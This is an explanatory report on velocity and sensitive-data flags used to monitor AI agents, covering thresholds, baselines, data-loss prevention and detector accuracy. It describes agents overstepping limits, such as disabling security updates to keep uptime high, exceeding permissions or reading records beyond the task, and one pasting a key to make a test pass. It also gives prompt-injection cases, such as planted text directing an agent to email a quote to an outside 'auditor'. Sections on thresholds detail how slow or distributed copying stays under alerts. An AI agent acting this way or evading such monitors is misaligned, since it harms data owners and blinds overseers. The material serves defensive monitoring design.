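# Velocity and sensitive-data flags for autonomous AI agents: what they are meant to catch, what they miss and what false alarms cost

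## What are velocity and sensitive-data flags?

Velocity flags and sensitive-data flags are two kinds of automatic warning that organisations use to monitor AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using other software, for example to search a database, send email or run commands. A velocity flag goes up when an agent performs some action more than a set number of times, within a period or over a whole task. A sensitive-data flag goes up when an agent reads, uses or sends data that the organisation has classed as confidential, personal or secret. Both ideas are older than AI agents, and both are crude. They give a reviewer a place to start looking, but quite often the reviewer will find nothing wrong.

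### Agents, tool calls and the log

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, describes an agent as a language model joined to external tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. The model only produces text, so to act it issues a tool call, a request for an outside system to do one thing. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then picks its next step.

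In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to summarise third-quarter sales and email the report to the leadership team. The agent calls a database tool for the figures and then an email tool to send the report, using access rights the user has delegated to it. The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of the instruction, the calls and their results. In a good log, each call's entry has the time, the agent's identity, the tool name, the request details and the result. A velocity flag can work from little more than the times and tool names, while a sensitive-data flag depends on knowing what the data was, either from its content or from a label on its source.

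The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make agent logs longer, and that much of this material is repetitive, loosely structured or useless for oversight. Tools may also act outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors. The agencies therefore recommend logging tool use and results in a form that people can read. Both flags probably appeal in good part because counting calls is far easier than working out from pages of machine reasoning why the agent made them.

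### Flags, limits and verdicts

A flag is a warning that does not by itself stop an action. A limit blocks the action, so under a limit of three emails, the fourth is not sent. A verdict is a finding that harm occurred, normally made by a person who has investigated. Flags and limits are easy to confuse because the same number can be the threshold for either.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a security framework for agents, tested against simulated attacks, that treats the two kinds of threshold differently. If a tool call breaks a constraint from the user's own request, such as a spending cap or a named recipient, the framework blocks it. If the agent has only been more active than usual for that kind of task, the framework holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises the threshold so that the same level of activity doesn't trigger another hold.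 This hold is somewhere between a flag and a limit. The different treatment seems sound, because breaking an instruction is itself a violation, while unusual activity can have many innocent explanations.

Confirming fraud takes more work than flagging it. In the payment-card data described in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020), a transaction counts as fraud only after human investigators have consulted the card holder. The payments company Stripe, in *Payment fraud red flags*, calls warning signs probabilistic indicators and notes that each one, taken alone, may have an explanation.

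### Where the flags come from

The word "velocity" comes from payment-card fraud. Visa (2015) advised online merchants, ahead of the holiday season, to set velocity limits and to use controls that help decide when to flag a cardholder or a transaction. Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023) explains the reasons more clearly. Criminals run scripts that submit card payments in bulk, varying the card number, expiry date or security code until some combination works. Payments that test whether an account is active are often for less than ten dollars, and any one of them looks like a small purchase, so the sign of fraud is the number of attempts. Visa tells merchants to set thresholds on the number of transactions within a given time and to monitor velocity by internet address, device and email address. It says that several cards used with one email address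 and one device may be a reason for review, and it also suggests blocks, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins.

Fraud researchers apply the same idea numerically. In *GPT-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression in Financial Fraud Detection* (2024), the traditional velocity features are counts and sums over eleven time windows, from 15 minutes to 90 days. One feature counts how many times a given shipping email address appears in transactions during the window. A similar count of an agent's tool calls would in effect be a velocity flag.

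The flags also derive from monitoring employees for insider threats, which is harm from people who already have legitimate access. The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* recommends that organisations record what is normal for a person, role or department, called a baseline, and treat departures from it as possible signs of an incident. In one of its cases, a senior financial analyst came into the office every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a flash drive. Over two years he took and sold more than two million records. His employer had noticed the odd hours but attributed them to hard work.

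Both the volume and the kind of data in that case should have prompted questions. But if the employer had built a baseline from the analyst's own habits, after a few months it would have shown 20,000 records on a Sunday as normal. The Software Engineering Institute warns that a baseline may include misconduct already under way. A comparison with other analysts in similar jobs would have been more informative.

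The sensitive-data flag comes from data loss prevention, or DLP. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*, crediting the US standards body NIST, defines DLP as strategies and programs that detect and prevent the unauthorised use and transmission of sensitive data. DLP software therefore blocks activity as well as issuing warnings. The Software Engineering Institute says insider-risk teams should combine DLP logs with their other records, so security teams had reason to consider unusual activity and sensitive data together well before they monitored AI agents.

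### Why agents revived these tools

An employee in a support department can often open any customer's record. Organisations grant such broad access because they rely on things other than the access rule to prevent abuse. Du and colleagues name three: most users act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter most of the rest, and people take actions at a limited rate, whether they are acting correctly or making mistakes.

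Agents weaken all three supports. An agent does not fear dismissal or prosecution, it works at machine speed, and it may take actions that the rules permit but that a typical person would rarely take. Errico puts the pace at hundreds of tool calls a minute, a figure he takes from earlier work rather than his own measurements. Many agents will be slower, but at anything near that rate a person who has to approve each call cannot keep up, and Errico expects such approvals to become rubber-stamping. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also write that agents can outpace human monitoring, and that governance built for human actors does not always work for agents.

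Earlier software was also fast and undeterred by the threat of punishment, but Du and colleagues point out that it was mostly tightly scoped and deterministic. A backup script does the same thing every night, and an engineer can read it beforehand to see what it will do. An agent has a script's speed and something like an employee's discretion, so access rules designed for either one fit it poorly.

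An access rule normally judges one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable result. In an example from Du and colleagues, an attacker plants text in a log file that leads an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart the service, so every restart passes the check while the service stays down. In Errico's example, an agent is allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but doing one and then the other may amount to exfiltration, the removal of data from where it is allowed to be. A velocity flag is an obvious response to the restarts, and a sensitive-data flag is an obvious response to the use of the file.

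Errico's "may" matters because his own example of the quarterly sales report follows the same pattern. The agent reads from a company database and then sends an email, as the user asked. The cases differ in who receives the email and whether anyone wanted it sent, and a flag that records only "sensitive read, then email" includes neither fact.

Security practitioners have quickly applied the insider comparison to agents. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ recommends looking for "all of the usual insider things", such as access to unusual resources or operations that make no sense for the agent's role. Official insider-threat guidance has not gone as far. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA revised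 its insider-threat guide in September 2026 for the first time since 2020, and the new material on AI covers deception of employees but not the risk from agents themselves. Several of the people who pointed out this gap to SecureWorld work for companies that sell security products, so they stand to benefit if it is large. But CISA co-wrote the Australian guidance, which recommends DLP controls tuned specifically to agent behaviour.

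### Three sources of harm

The harm that these flags are meant to reveal can start in three places.

A person may misuse the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors imagine an agent that installs software patches and has write access across the company's file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch on every machine and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, which destroys the evidence in the logs.

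An outsider may hijack the agent by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent will read. Du and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to process a request for a price quote and send an acknowledgement to a named recipient. Text planted in the document tells the agent to also email the quote to an "external auditor". The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the instruction.

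An agent may also err or go beyond its task without anyone intending harm. The agencies mention an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime, and which disables security updates because they require reboots. They also describe a group of agents with a small flaw in how they hand work to one another. The agents keep replanning and redelegating the same vague subtasks until the volume of tool calls strains the system.

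Security Magazine sorts human insider incidents in much the same way, by whether the insider was malicious, negligent or compromised. The parallel is useful but imperfect because, unlike a malicious employee, a misused agent acts on someone else's bad intention. An investigator has to look past the agent's account to find whoever wrote the instruction.

A flag does not distinguish between these sources. Reading five hundred customer records in an hour leaves the same pattern in the log whether the cause is a dishonest employee, a poisoned email or a programming mistake. This makes detection easier, since nobody has to guess at motives before raising an alarm, but the reviewer still has to find the cause, because each one needs a very different remedy. Both flags would also miss some of these harms. Disabling updates takes a single action and touches no confidential data. Deleting the firewall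 logs might also take only one command, and would raise a sensitive-data flag only if someone had classed the logs as sensitive.

### The support agent, and three terms for errors

Suppose a company's customer-support agent looks up customers' records to answer queries. It reads an average of 40 records an hour, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures how far the hourly counts typically are from the average; if they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of hours will have between 30 and 50 reads. An hour with 55 reads is probably just a busy afternoon, but 400 reads would need an explanation, though a product recall could be a legitimate one. Every record contains personal data, so a sensitive-data flag that fired on each read would fire 40 times in an average hour, nearly always because the agent was doing its job.

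An alert on legitimate activity, such as that on the afternoon of the recall, is a false positive. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real problems, calculated as true positives divided by the sum of true and false positives (Lucas and Jurgovsky). The base rate is the share of all activity, flagged or not, that is harmful.

A low base rate of harm lowers a flag's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. When harm is very rare, even a flag that seldom fires on legitimate activity will produce mostly false positives, because there is so much legitimate activity. Lucas and Jurgovsky describe this in card fraud, where only a very small fraction of transactions are fraudulent and precision tends towards zero as the imbalance grows. They add that investigators have time for only a limited number of alerts, which makes precision among the highest-scoring transactions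 especially important.

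## What does a velocity flag count, and which patterns is it meant to catch?

To set up a velocity flag, an organisation chooses something to count, a period or task to count it over, and a threshold. Most agents do several kinds of thing, so choosing what to count is harder for them than for the support agent, which mostly reads records. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends recording which tools an agent uses, how often it calls them, how much data it moves, how many errors it encounters and what it costs to run. Each count helps detect a different kind of problem, but each also rises for harmless reasons.

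| What the flag counts | Pattern it should catch | Innocent activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A runaway loop, in which the agent keeps retrying a failed step | A large job with many small steps |
| Writes and deletions | Mass deletion or overwriting | A scheduled clear-out of old files |
| Records or bytes read | Bulk copying | A month-end report or nightly backup |
| Sign-ins | Use of a stolen credential | Reconnection after an outage |
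| Refused requests | Probing for access | A permission that an administrator removed by mistake |
| Payments | Many small transfers that add up to a large one | Payday |
| Tokens | A loop, or an attacker running up the bill | A hard problem |

The tokens in the last row are the chunks of text a language model reads and writes, and model providers usually charge for them.

### Choosing the unit

One call to a database tool can return 4,000 records, and one command from an agent with command-line access can delete a whole directory. A flag that counts calls would count one in each case. To catch bulk copying or mass deletion, the organisation has to count the records returned or the files deleted, which it can do only if the log includes those numbers.

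Counting calls works better for catching loops. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a local university, gives the example of an agent that overwhelms a database with inefficient or repeated queries. It classes this as a failure of the agent, with no attacker involved.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured this kind of waste by having eight language models attempt 500 software-repair problems four times each. On any given problem, the expensive runs had many more repeated views and edits of the same files than the cheap ones. Among the models that spent the most, about half of all file actions were repeats. Counting near-identical calls would therefore probably detect loops better than counting all calls, although an agent that rereads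 a file after editing it may only be checking its work.

### From a count to an alert

The simplest flag uses a fixed threshold and a sliding window. Each time the agent acts, the software counts the actions of that type over, say, the past 60 minutes and compares the total with the threshold. Counting by clock hour instead would miss some bursts that run from one hour into the next. An agent that reads 65 records between 9:30 and 10:00, and 65 more by 10:30, stays under a limit of 70 in each clock hour despite reading 130 records in 60 minutes.

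*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a security monitor for agents with three default velocity thresholds: 10 calls to one tool within five seconds, 20 to one tool within a minute, and 60 calls of any sort within a minute. The five-second rule carries the highest risk score, and it would catch a burst of a dozen calls that would not trigger the other two. The score feeds into one of six measures that help determine how closely the monitor reviews an action. Operators can change all the thresholds, and some would have to, because an agent working at the pace Errico gives, hundreds of calls a minute, would always be over the limit of 60.

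A threshold can also come from the agent's own history. The usual calculation is the z-score, which expresses how far a new count x lies from the average, in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The support agent averages 40 records an hour with a standard deviation of 10, so an hour with 60 reads scores 2. If the company flags any score above 3, the threshold is 40 + 3 × 10 = 70 records an hour.

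Copying 4,000 records in an hour scores 396 and triggers the flag. A legitimate month-end job that reads 400 records scores 36 and also triggers it. Raising the threshold above 400 records an hour would prevent that false alarm and still catch the copy of 4,000, but anyone could then take several hundred records an hour without an alert. A separate threshold for the month-end job would be better, provided the log shows which task the agent was working on.

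If the hourly counts follow a bell curve, an ordinary hour will exceed 70 about once in 740 hours, or roughly once a month for an agent that works around the clock. If they don't, as many as one hour in ten could be at least three standard deviations above the average. Agents' activity can be very lopsided. Bai and colleagues found that token use had a long tail, with the problem that used the most tokens taking about seven million more than the one that used the fewest.

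Setting the threshold at a high quantile of past activity requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The company sorts the past month's hourly counts and sets the threshold at the value that 99 per cent of them fell below. A single extreme hour hardly moves this threshold but can badly distort a z-score. One month-end job of 400 records in a month of hourly counts raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 17, and the three-deviation threshold from 70 to about 91.

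A threshold set at the 99 per cent quantile will wrongly flag about one ordinary hour in a hundred, or seven a month. A stricter quantile reduces that number but needs more history, since a peak that comes once in a thousand hours might not appear in six weeks of records.

Any of these thresholds can move as the agent's activity changes. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes a method that calculates z-scores from a rolling window of recent activity and compares combined scores with a moving average that gives the latest values more weight. Suppose the company keeps such an average of the support agent's hourly reads, with a weight of one-tenth for each new hour. If the agent goes from 40 reads an hour to 60 and stays there, the average reaches 53 after ten hours, and 60 soon looks ordinary. This adjustment is useful if the support desk has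 become busier, but it could also hide someone copying records.

### Rates and running totals

Even with a fixed threshold of 70 records an hour, an agent that reads 60 an hour never sets off the flag, though it reads 1,440 records a day instead of the usual 960. The flag measures activity per unit of time, so anyone who works slowly enough can stay under the threshold. A running total of activity since the start of the day or the task catches this slow accumulation.

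A daily total would work fairly well for the support agent. If its hourly counts vary independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 49 (10 × √24), and a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is about 1,107 records. An agent reading 60 records an hour would pass that in its nineteenth hour. In practice, busy hours tend to fall on the same days, which makes daily totals more variable and raises the threshold.

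A thief could also go slower. At 46 records an hour, the agent reads 1,104 a day, just under the threshold. Over 30 days, that is 4,320 more records than normal, and more than were taken in the fast copy. A monthly total would reveal the theft, but probably after the thief had taken most of the records.

Someone could also spread the copying over several agents. If the company runs ten copies of the support agent and each reads 60 records an hour, no copy reaches the threshold of 70. Together they read 600 an hour instead of 400, which is above the group threshold of about 495 that would apply if the copies vary independently. Visa counts card payments by device and email address as well as by card for the same reason. The company has to decide whose actions to add together. Counting each agent separately is sensible for catching loops but may be wrong for catching theft.

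A per-task total counts actions regardless of how long the task takes. If a support query normally needs one or two records, a threshold of five per query fires on the sixth read. This threshold fails if an attacker spreads the reads over many queries, so the company would still want a daily total.

*Persistent Billable State* (2026), a study of attacks that inflate the cost of running an agent, tests several totals of this kind:

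- **Tokens:** the strictest setting allows 20,000 per session, and the most relaxed allows 200,000.
- **Tool calls:** the range is from 10 to 30 in total, with a separate cap on how many turns in a row may use tools.
- **Cost:** the software ends the session once it has cost more than 5 cents on the strictest setting, or 50 cents on the most relaxed.

The cost cut-off stops the next call but cannot recover what the last one spent, so it helps to check for sudden growth as well. The study's check compares the size of the model's input on each turn with the previous turn's, and triggers when the increase exceeds a fixed amount or a set proportion of the first turn's input.

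These totals are limits, not flags, and they are probably much too low for coding work. Some of the models Bai and colleagues tested used more than 1.5 million tokens on an average problem.

### Designs for sign-ins and payments

Microsoft sells a working version of the baseline approach. Its Entra ID Protection service, which looks for signs that someone has taken over an account, now covers agents that have an identity on the company's Entra Agent ID platform. Microsoft says the service compares each agent with its own baseline. Three of its detections bear on velocity or probing:

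- **Sign-in spike:** the agent signed in more often than it usually does, which can indicate that an attacker is using automation or a toolkit.
- **Failed access attempt:** the agent tried and failed to reach a resource it has no authorisation for. An attacker may be reusing the agent's access token, the digital pass that proves its identity, in the wrong place.
- **Unfamiliar resource access:** the agent targeted resources it doesn't usually touch, perhaps because an attacker wants something beyond the agent's purpose.

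Only the sign-in spike is clearly a velocity flag. The other two, as Microsoft describes them, depend on whether the agent had permission or had accessed the resource before, so a single attempt might trigger them. The description gives no time window or threshold, so a customer cannot tell from it how many sign-ins count as a spike.

Counting sign-ins can also miss bulk copying, because an agent could sign in once, as it does every morning, and then read 4,000 records. The spike detection seems best suited to catching stolen credentials, since the thief has to sign in. An organisation worried about bulk copying would need to count records separately.

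The service lets an administrator mark a flagged agent as safe, which tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity in future. That would prevent repeated flags for a recurring month-end job, but the system would also treat more activity as normal if someone later misused the same agent.

The other design is a worked example in *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025), which proposes a standard file where an organisation writes down an agent's rules in a form that software can check. The example is a retail bank's payments agent, with a detector named VelocitySpike that fires when its one-hour count exceeds 3. The bank must keep that count in its logs for 90 days and review the detectors' performance every 14 days. None of the example's printed rules for allowing, escalating or refusing a payment mentions velocity, so VelocitySpike appears to be a flag and not a limit.

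Mavračić checks that the specification file is complete and consistent but does not measure how much fraud a threshold of 3 would catch. The example also doesn't specify whose activity the detector counts. Four payments in an hour might be unusual for one customer, but an agent that serves all of a bank's customers would make that many almost immediately.

As with any rate threshold, an agent can stay under this one and still move a large sum. The example lets the agent pay up to 2,000 at a time to an existing payee if the other risk checks are clear. Three such payments an hour come to 144,000 over a day, and VelocitySpike would never fire. To catch many small transfers, the bank would need to keep a running total of the money as well as count the payments.

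### Why an agent's baseline is hard to establish

Baselines for human users are already troublesome, and agents make some of the problems worse. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that each person's normal behaviour changes over time, so analysts have to keep adjusting the model, and that a model built on one company's staff rarely works at another.

A new agent has no history, and a short history can keep a flag from ever firing. If the company calculates the mean and standard deviation from the last ten hours, including the hour under test, no count can score above 3, because an extreme count also raises the standard deviation it is measured against. A copy of 4,000 records would therefore pass without an alert.

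The history also has to be free of misconduct, which the mortgage analyst's was not. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes a threat-detection system that learns profiles of normal behaviour. Where records are limited or someone may already have broken in, the paper suggests generating normal activity in a controlled test environment or reusing profiles from similar systems. Both would help in a new agent's first weeks, but a test environment may well not include month-end activity, and human baselines have transferred poorly, which is a reason to be cautious about reused profiles.

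Many agents also work in bursts by design, sitting idle until someone gives them a job and then making many calls at once. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, shows how much the timing can matter. In a simulation of a large technology company's systems, 39 cases of bulk data theft, such as reads of whole database tables, escaped every detection method that kept false alarms to a workable number.

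Canale then added z-scores that compared each account's reads of each table with its usual reads at that hour, and a similar check on the volume of data copied between systems. These found 29 of the 39 with no extra false alarms. Versions that ignored the hour fired on nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 cases with a spike in copying between systems, presumably because the backups had inflated the standard deviation. Canale wrote the fix after seeing which cases had been missed, so 29 is probably a best case.

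Not all bursts are predictable. Bai and colleagues found that two runs of the same task could differ by as much as 30 times in total tokens, although the largest run typically used about twice as many as the smallest. A threshold low enough to catch a doubling would also flag a lot of ordinary work.

An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly when someone updates its model or its instructions. In the same experiments, two of the models used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that when researchers cut a full task specification down to a plain description of the problem, token use rose by 29.7 per cent and the number of turns an agent needed to succeed rose by 16.4 per cent. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of adding a feature to a program, using the same model, varied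 about 2.5-fold depending on the software around the model.

Suppose an update makes the support agent read 50% more records for the same work, so that it averages 60 an hour instead of 40, with a standard deviation of 15. About a quarter of its hours would now exceed the old threshold of 70 and set off the flag. An update that cut its average from 40 to 20 would cause no alerts, but someone could then take 50 extra records an hour without setting off the flag. The company could discard the old baseline after every update, but it would then have no history for setting a new threshold. Rerunning a sample of past tasks on the new version before release would give a rough idea of how far to move the threshold.

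A company can set some thresholds without a baseline. If a support query concerns one customer, the company can choose a limit of five records per query from the nature of the job, and a new model doesn't change that. Setting a threshold is much harder for open-ended work such as software repair, where people are poor at guessing how much an agent ought to do. Bai and colleagues found only a modest rank correlation (0.32) between experts' ratings of a problem's difficulty and the tokens agents spent on it. The models' forecasts of their own token use were not much better, with a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use. They were also consistently too low, so a company that based its thresholds on them would get alerts on plenty of legitimate work.

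## How does a flag recognise sensitive data, and which patterns is it meant to catch?

Before a sensitive-data flag can fire, someone has to decide which data is sensitive. Organisations mostly decide this by searching for text patterns, asking people to label data, training a classifier, or treating everything in a certain place as sensitive. Each method produces different kinds of errors, so many products combine them.

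### Text patterns and the Luhn test

A pattern detector looks for text with a known shape. A US Social Security number, for example, has nine digits in groups of three, two and four. Payment card numbers usually have 16 digits, but many order numbers do too, so a good detector also applies a checksum, an arithmetic test that genuine card numbers pass.

Software checks card numbers with the Luhn test. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, doubling turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, which add up to 22. The other eight digits add 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes. The same steps give 64 for 1234 5678 9012 3456, so it fails.

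The test is good at catching mistyped card numbers but much weaker at telling card numbers from other numbers. For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit makes the number pass, so about one in ten random 16-digit order numbers will pass as card numbers.

Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, illustrate both kinds of error in the guidance for a detector they built at Cisco. A message that gives 4111 1111 1111 1111 as an order number contains no card number, though the digits pass the checksum. A customer who writes "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456" presents it as a card number, and a reviewer may want to see it even though it fails the checksum. Their detector therefore relies on the surrounding words and leaves the checksum to a later step.

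### Labels, classifiers and locations

People can label sensitive information that has no fixed pattern, such as a merger plan, but they forget to do it and they disagree. For *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a test collection of personal information in 25 languages, two annotators checked 510 items. They agreed on how sensitive an item was 90.5 per cent of the time, but their kappa score, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25. By that measure, chance alone would have produced about 87 per cent agreement. The annotators had written rules to follow, so busy office staff would probably do worse.

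A trained classifier learns from examples and can use context to tell an order number from a card number. It tends to fail on unfamiliar material, or to find the right text but put it in the wrong category. Hsu and Berlin give the example of a one-sentence request in German for a card number to pay diploma fees. One rival detector classed the number as a tax identifier and another as a phone number. The mistake matters if the company blocks tax numbers but only records phone numbers.

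Classifying data by location takes the least work because nobody has to examine the content. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) treat whatever an agent finds in a corporate database as confidential and anything from the open web as public. Errors usually occur when a file's location doesn't match its content. For example, a canteen menu in the personnel folder counts as sensitive, while a payroll spreadsheet that someone exported to a shared drive does not.

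### Measured accuracy

Researchers often test Presidio, an open-source detector originally developed by Microsoft that combines text patterns with software that finds names. Its results vary widely between tests. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) compared four detectors on 1,773 hand-checked scans of business documents. Presidio found 97 per cent of the documents with Social Security numbers, Google's detector 93 per cent, Amazon's 77 per cent and Microsoft's Azure service 70 per cent. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Presidio found every Social Security number, but in *PIIBench* (2026) it found none of 23 card numbers. That sample is small, and a detection counted only if it marked exactly the right stretch of text. Presidio may also have missed card numbers because they were invented and failed the checksum.

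Patterns are much worse at finding information without a standard format. Vats and colleagues rank health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth among the most sensitive categories, and Presidio found only 7 per cent of the items at that level. The large language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74 and 77 per cent. But language models can miss data that simpler tools find. The one in *Mind the Gap* found 77.7 per cent of people's names in unfamiliar text, while spaCy, a much simpler tool, found 95.1 per cent.

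The rate of false alarms also depends on the text being scanned. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that about half of Presidio's date-of-birth detections were wrong, because it flagged any date. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), only about a quarter of what Presidio marked was personal information, because it also marked numbers in the exercises as identifiers. An agent that works on invoices or payroll handles many dates and long numbers, so its false-alarm rate may be closer to these than to the rate for ordinary prose.

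A detector's score can change drastically with the definition of a correct detection. Hsu and Berlin set their detector's threshold for each category so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1 per cent of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. With the same output, it found 92.3 per cent of the Social Security numbers in one dataset under their own definition and 23.7 per cent under the dataset's original labels. The original labels often counted a bare string as an identifier, such as "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence with no mention of a passport. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the vendor counted as a correct detection.

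### Where a check can sit

Suppose a customer, Ana Novak, tells the support agent that the company charged her twice. The agent fetches her record, which contains her address, her card number and a note that she was recently in hospital.

The earliest check runs when the software fetches the record. It can use everything in the record and where it came from, but not what the agent will do with the data, because that hasn't happened yet. The software then puts the record into the prompt, the text it sends to the model. If another company hosts the model, sending the prompt also sends the data outside the organisation. A check before sending can remove the card number. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) mentions a system called AirGapAgent that limits the private data supplied to a conversation.

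The agent next calls a refund tool and perhaps a calendar tool. A check on each tool's arguments, the details the agent passes to it, can compare them with what the tool needs. The refund tool may need the card number, but the calendar tool doesn't need the hospital note. A check on the reply covers what the agent is about to tell Novak, and a check at the exit covers anything going to an outside address, such as a message to a courier.

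In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents are moving sensitive data. Do you know where?*, Gidi Cohen claims that almost nobody audits the data passing between tools. Cohen runs Bonfy.AI, a security company that sells a product for this, so the claim deserves some caution. In one version of the product, the agent asks mid-task whether it may share something. A hijacked agent might not ask, which is a good reason for the surrounding software to check every call as well.

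### Too early or too late

A check on what an agent reads would be set off by every lookup the support agent makes, and it suits a payroll agent no better. A payroll agent that reads the salaries and bank accounts of 500 employees would cause at least 500 alerts about normal work every payday. Reviewers would soon ignore these alerts, and would probably also ignore the ones raised when someone misused the agent to collect the same records.

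A check at the exit would raise far fewer alerts, because it could fire only when payroll data goes somewhere other than the bank or the tax authority. But if the check only raises an alert, the email has gone before anyone reads the warning. Holding the email for review would prevent the leak, but only at exits the company has thought of. Costa and colleagues point out that even a web search can have effects that outsiders observe, so an agent that puts an employee's salary into a search query may already have disclosed it.

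The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), an October survey of 433 IT and security professionals, suggests that late detection is common. Among respondents who had experienced data loss, 16 per cent said DLP had blocked their most significant incident before data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* describes the figure as a share of reported detections rather than of those respondents, and adds that organisations caught just over a third of incidents after the data had gone.

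The 16 per cent figure probably understates how often DLP works, since a company is less likely to remember a blocked transfer as its most significant incident. The survey's sponsor, Jazz, also sells an alternative to conventional DLP and advertises on the survey's page that the rule-based approach is broken. A finding perhaps more relevant to agents is that only 29 per cent of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of sensitive data sent to generative AI tools, so most would struggle to say what data had left in prompts.

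### Confidential files sent outside

The most obvious target for a sensitive-data flag is an agent that sends confidential files outside the organisation, and a flag can detect some of these transfers without recognising the content. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for agents that customers run on Google's hosting service, all of which were still listed as previews in May 2026. Five cover attempts to take data from Google's database services, BigQuery and Cloud SQL.

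| What the agent did | Default severity |
|---|---|
| Saved BigQuery data outside the organisation, for example by copying it | High |
| Exported Cloud SQL data to a bucket outside the organisation | High |
| Exported Cloud SQL data to the organisation's own bucket, which is open to the public | High |
| Extracted BigQuery data to an outside bucket or a public one | Low |
| Tried to reach BigQuery data behind a protected boundary | Low |

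The first four detectors flag a transfer based on who owns the destination or whether the public can open it, so encrypting or rewording the data doesn't affect them. But exporting canteen menus to a supplier's bucket gets the same severity as exporting salaries by the same route. The severities are also a little odd, because copying a BigQuery table outside the organisation rates high while extracting the same data to an outside bucket rates low. A team that reviewed only high-severity findings would miss the extraction.

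None of the five covers email, so catching an agent that attached the payroll file to a message would require a different check. Google has another detector for agents that launch a remote file-copying tool, but its monitoring process can take up to a minute to start, and a very short-lived agent might finish before then.

### Secrets, other people's data and access beyond the task

Secrets are passwords, private keys and the access keys that programs use to sign in to other services. A coding agent might paste a working key into a program to get a test to pass, and then publish the program. Many keys have a recognisable format that a pattern detector can catch, but only if someone has added the pattern. The tests in *SurrogateShield* included 32 access keys of a kind that Presidio did not look for. Google Cloud's detectors also cover an earlier step, when an agent runs a command that searches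 for private keys or passwords. Secrets also end up in logs, because a log that records every tool argument, as a sensitive-data flag may require, will include any password that the agent passes to a tool.

Scanning the content of a reply does little to help catch an agent showing one person's data to another, because a correct reply should also contain personal data, as long as it is the recipient's own. The check has to compare whose record each detail came from with who will read the reply. Larson and Leach found a related limitation: none of the four detectors they tested could distinguish a home address from an employer's.

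An agent can also read more than its task requires. If the support agent opens a neighbour's record while handling Novak's refund, it may have permission to do so, and the record looks like any other. Only comparing the access with the task shows that something is wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey. The figure may leave out cases like the neighbour's record, where the agent stayed within its permissions but went beyond its task.

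### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow tracking deals with several of these patterns by labelling data when the agent reads it and keeping the label attached afterwards. Rules then restrict where data with that label may go. In FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues describe, the label can list the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two sources, the result may go only to people on both lists. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

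Before a tool call sends anything, the software compares the recipients with those listed on the label and refuses the call if any are missing from the list. Novak's record could carry a label that names her, the support team and the billing team. The agent could then discuss the record with her, but not with another customer or a stranger, even if nothing in it matched a pattern. The software could raise a flag instead of refusing the call.

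Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model has used, so the software assumes it used all of them. Suppose the agent also reads a staff-only memo on refunds. Everything it writes from then on carries the staff-only label, and the rule blocks its reply to Novak even if the reply contains nothing from the memo.

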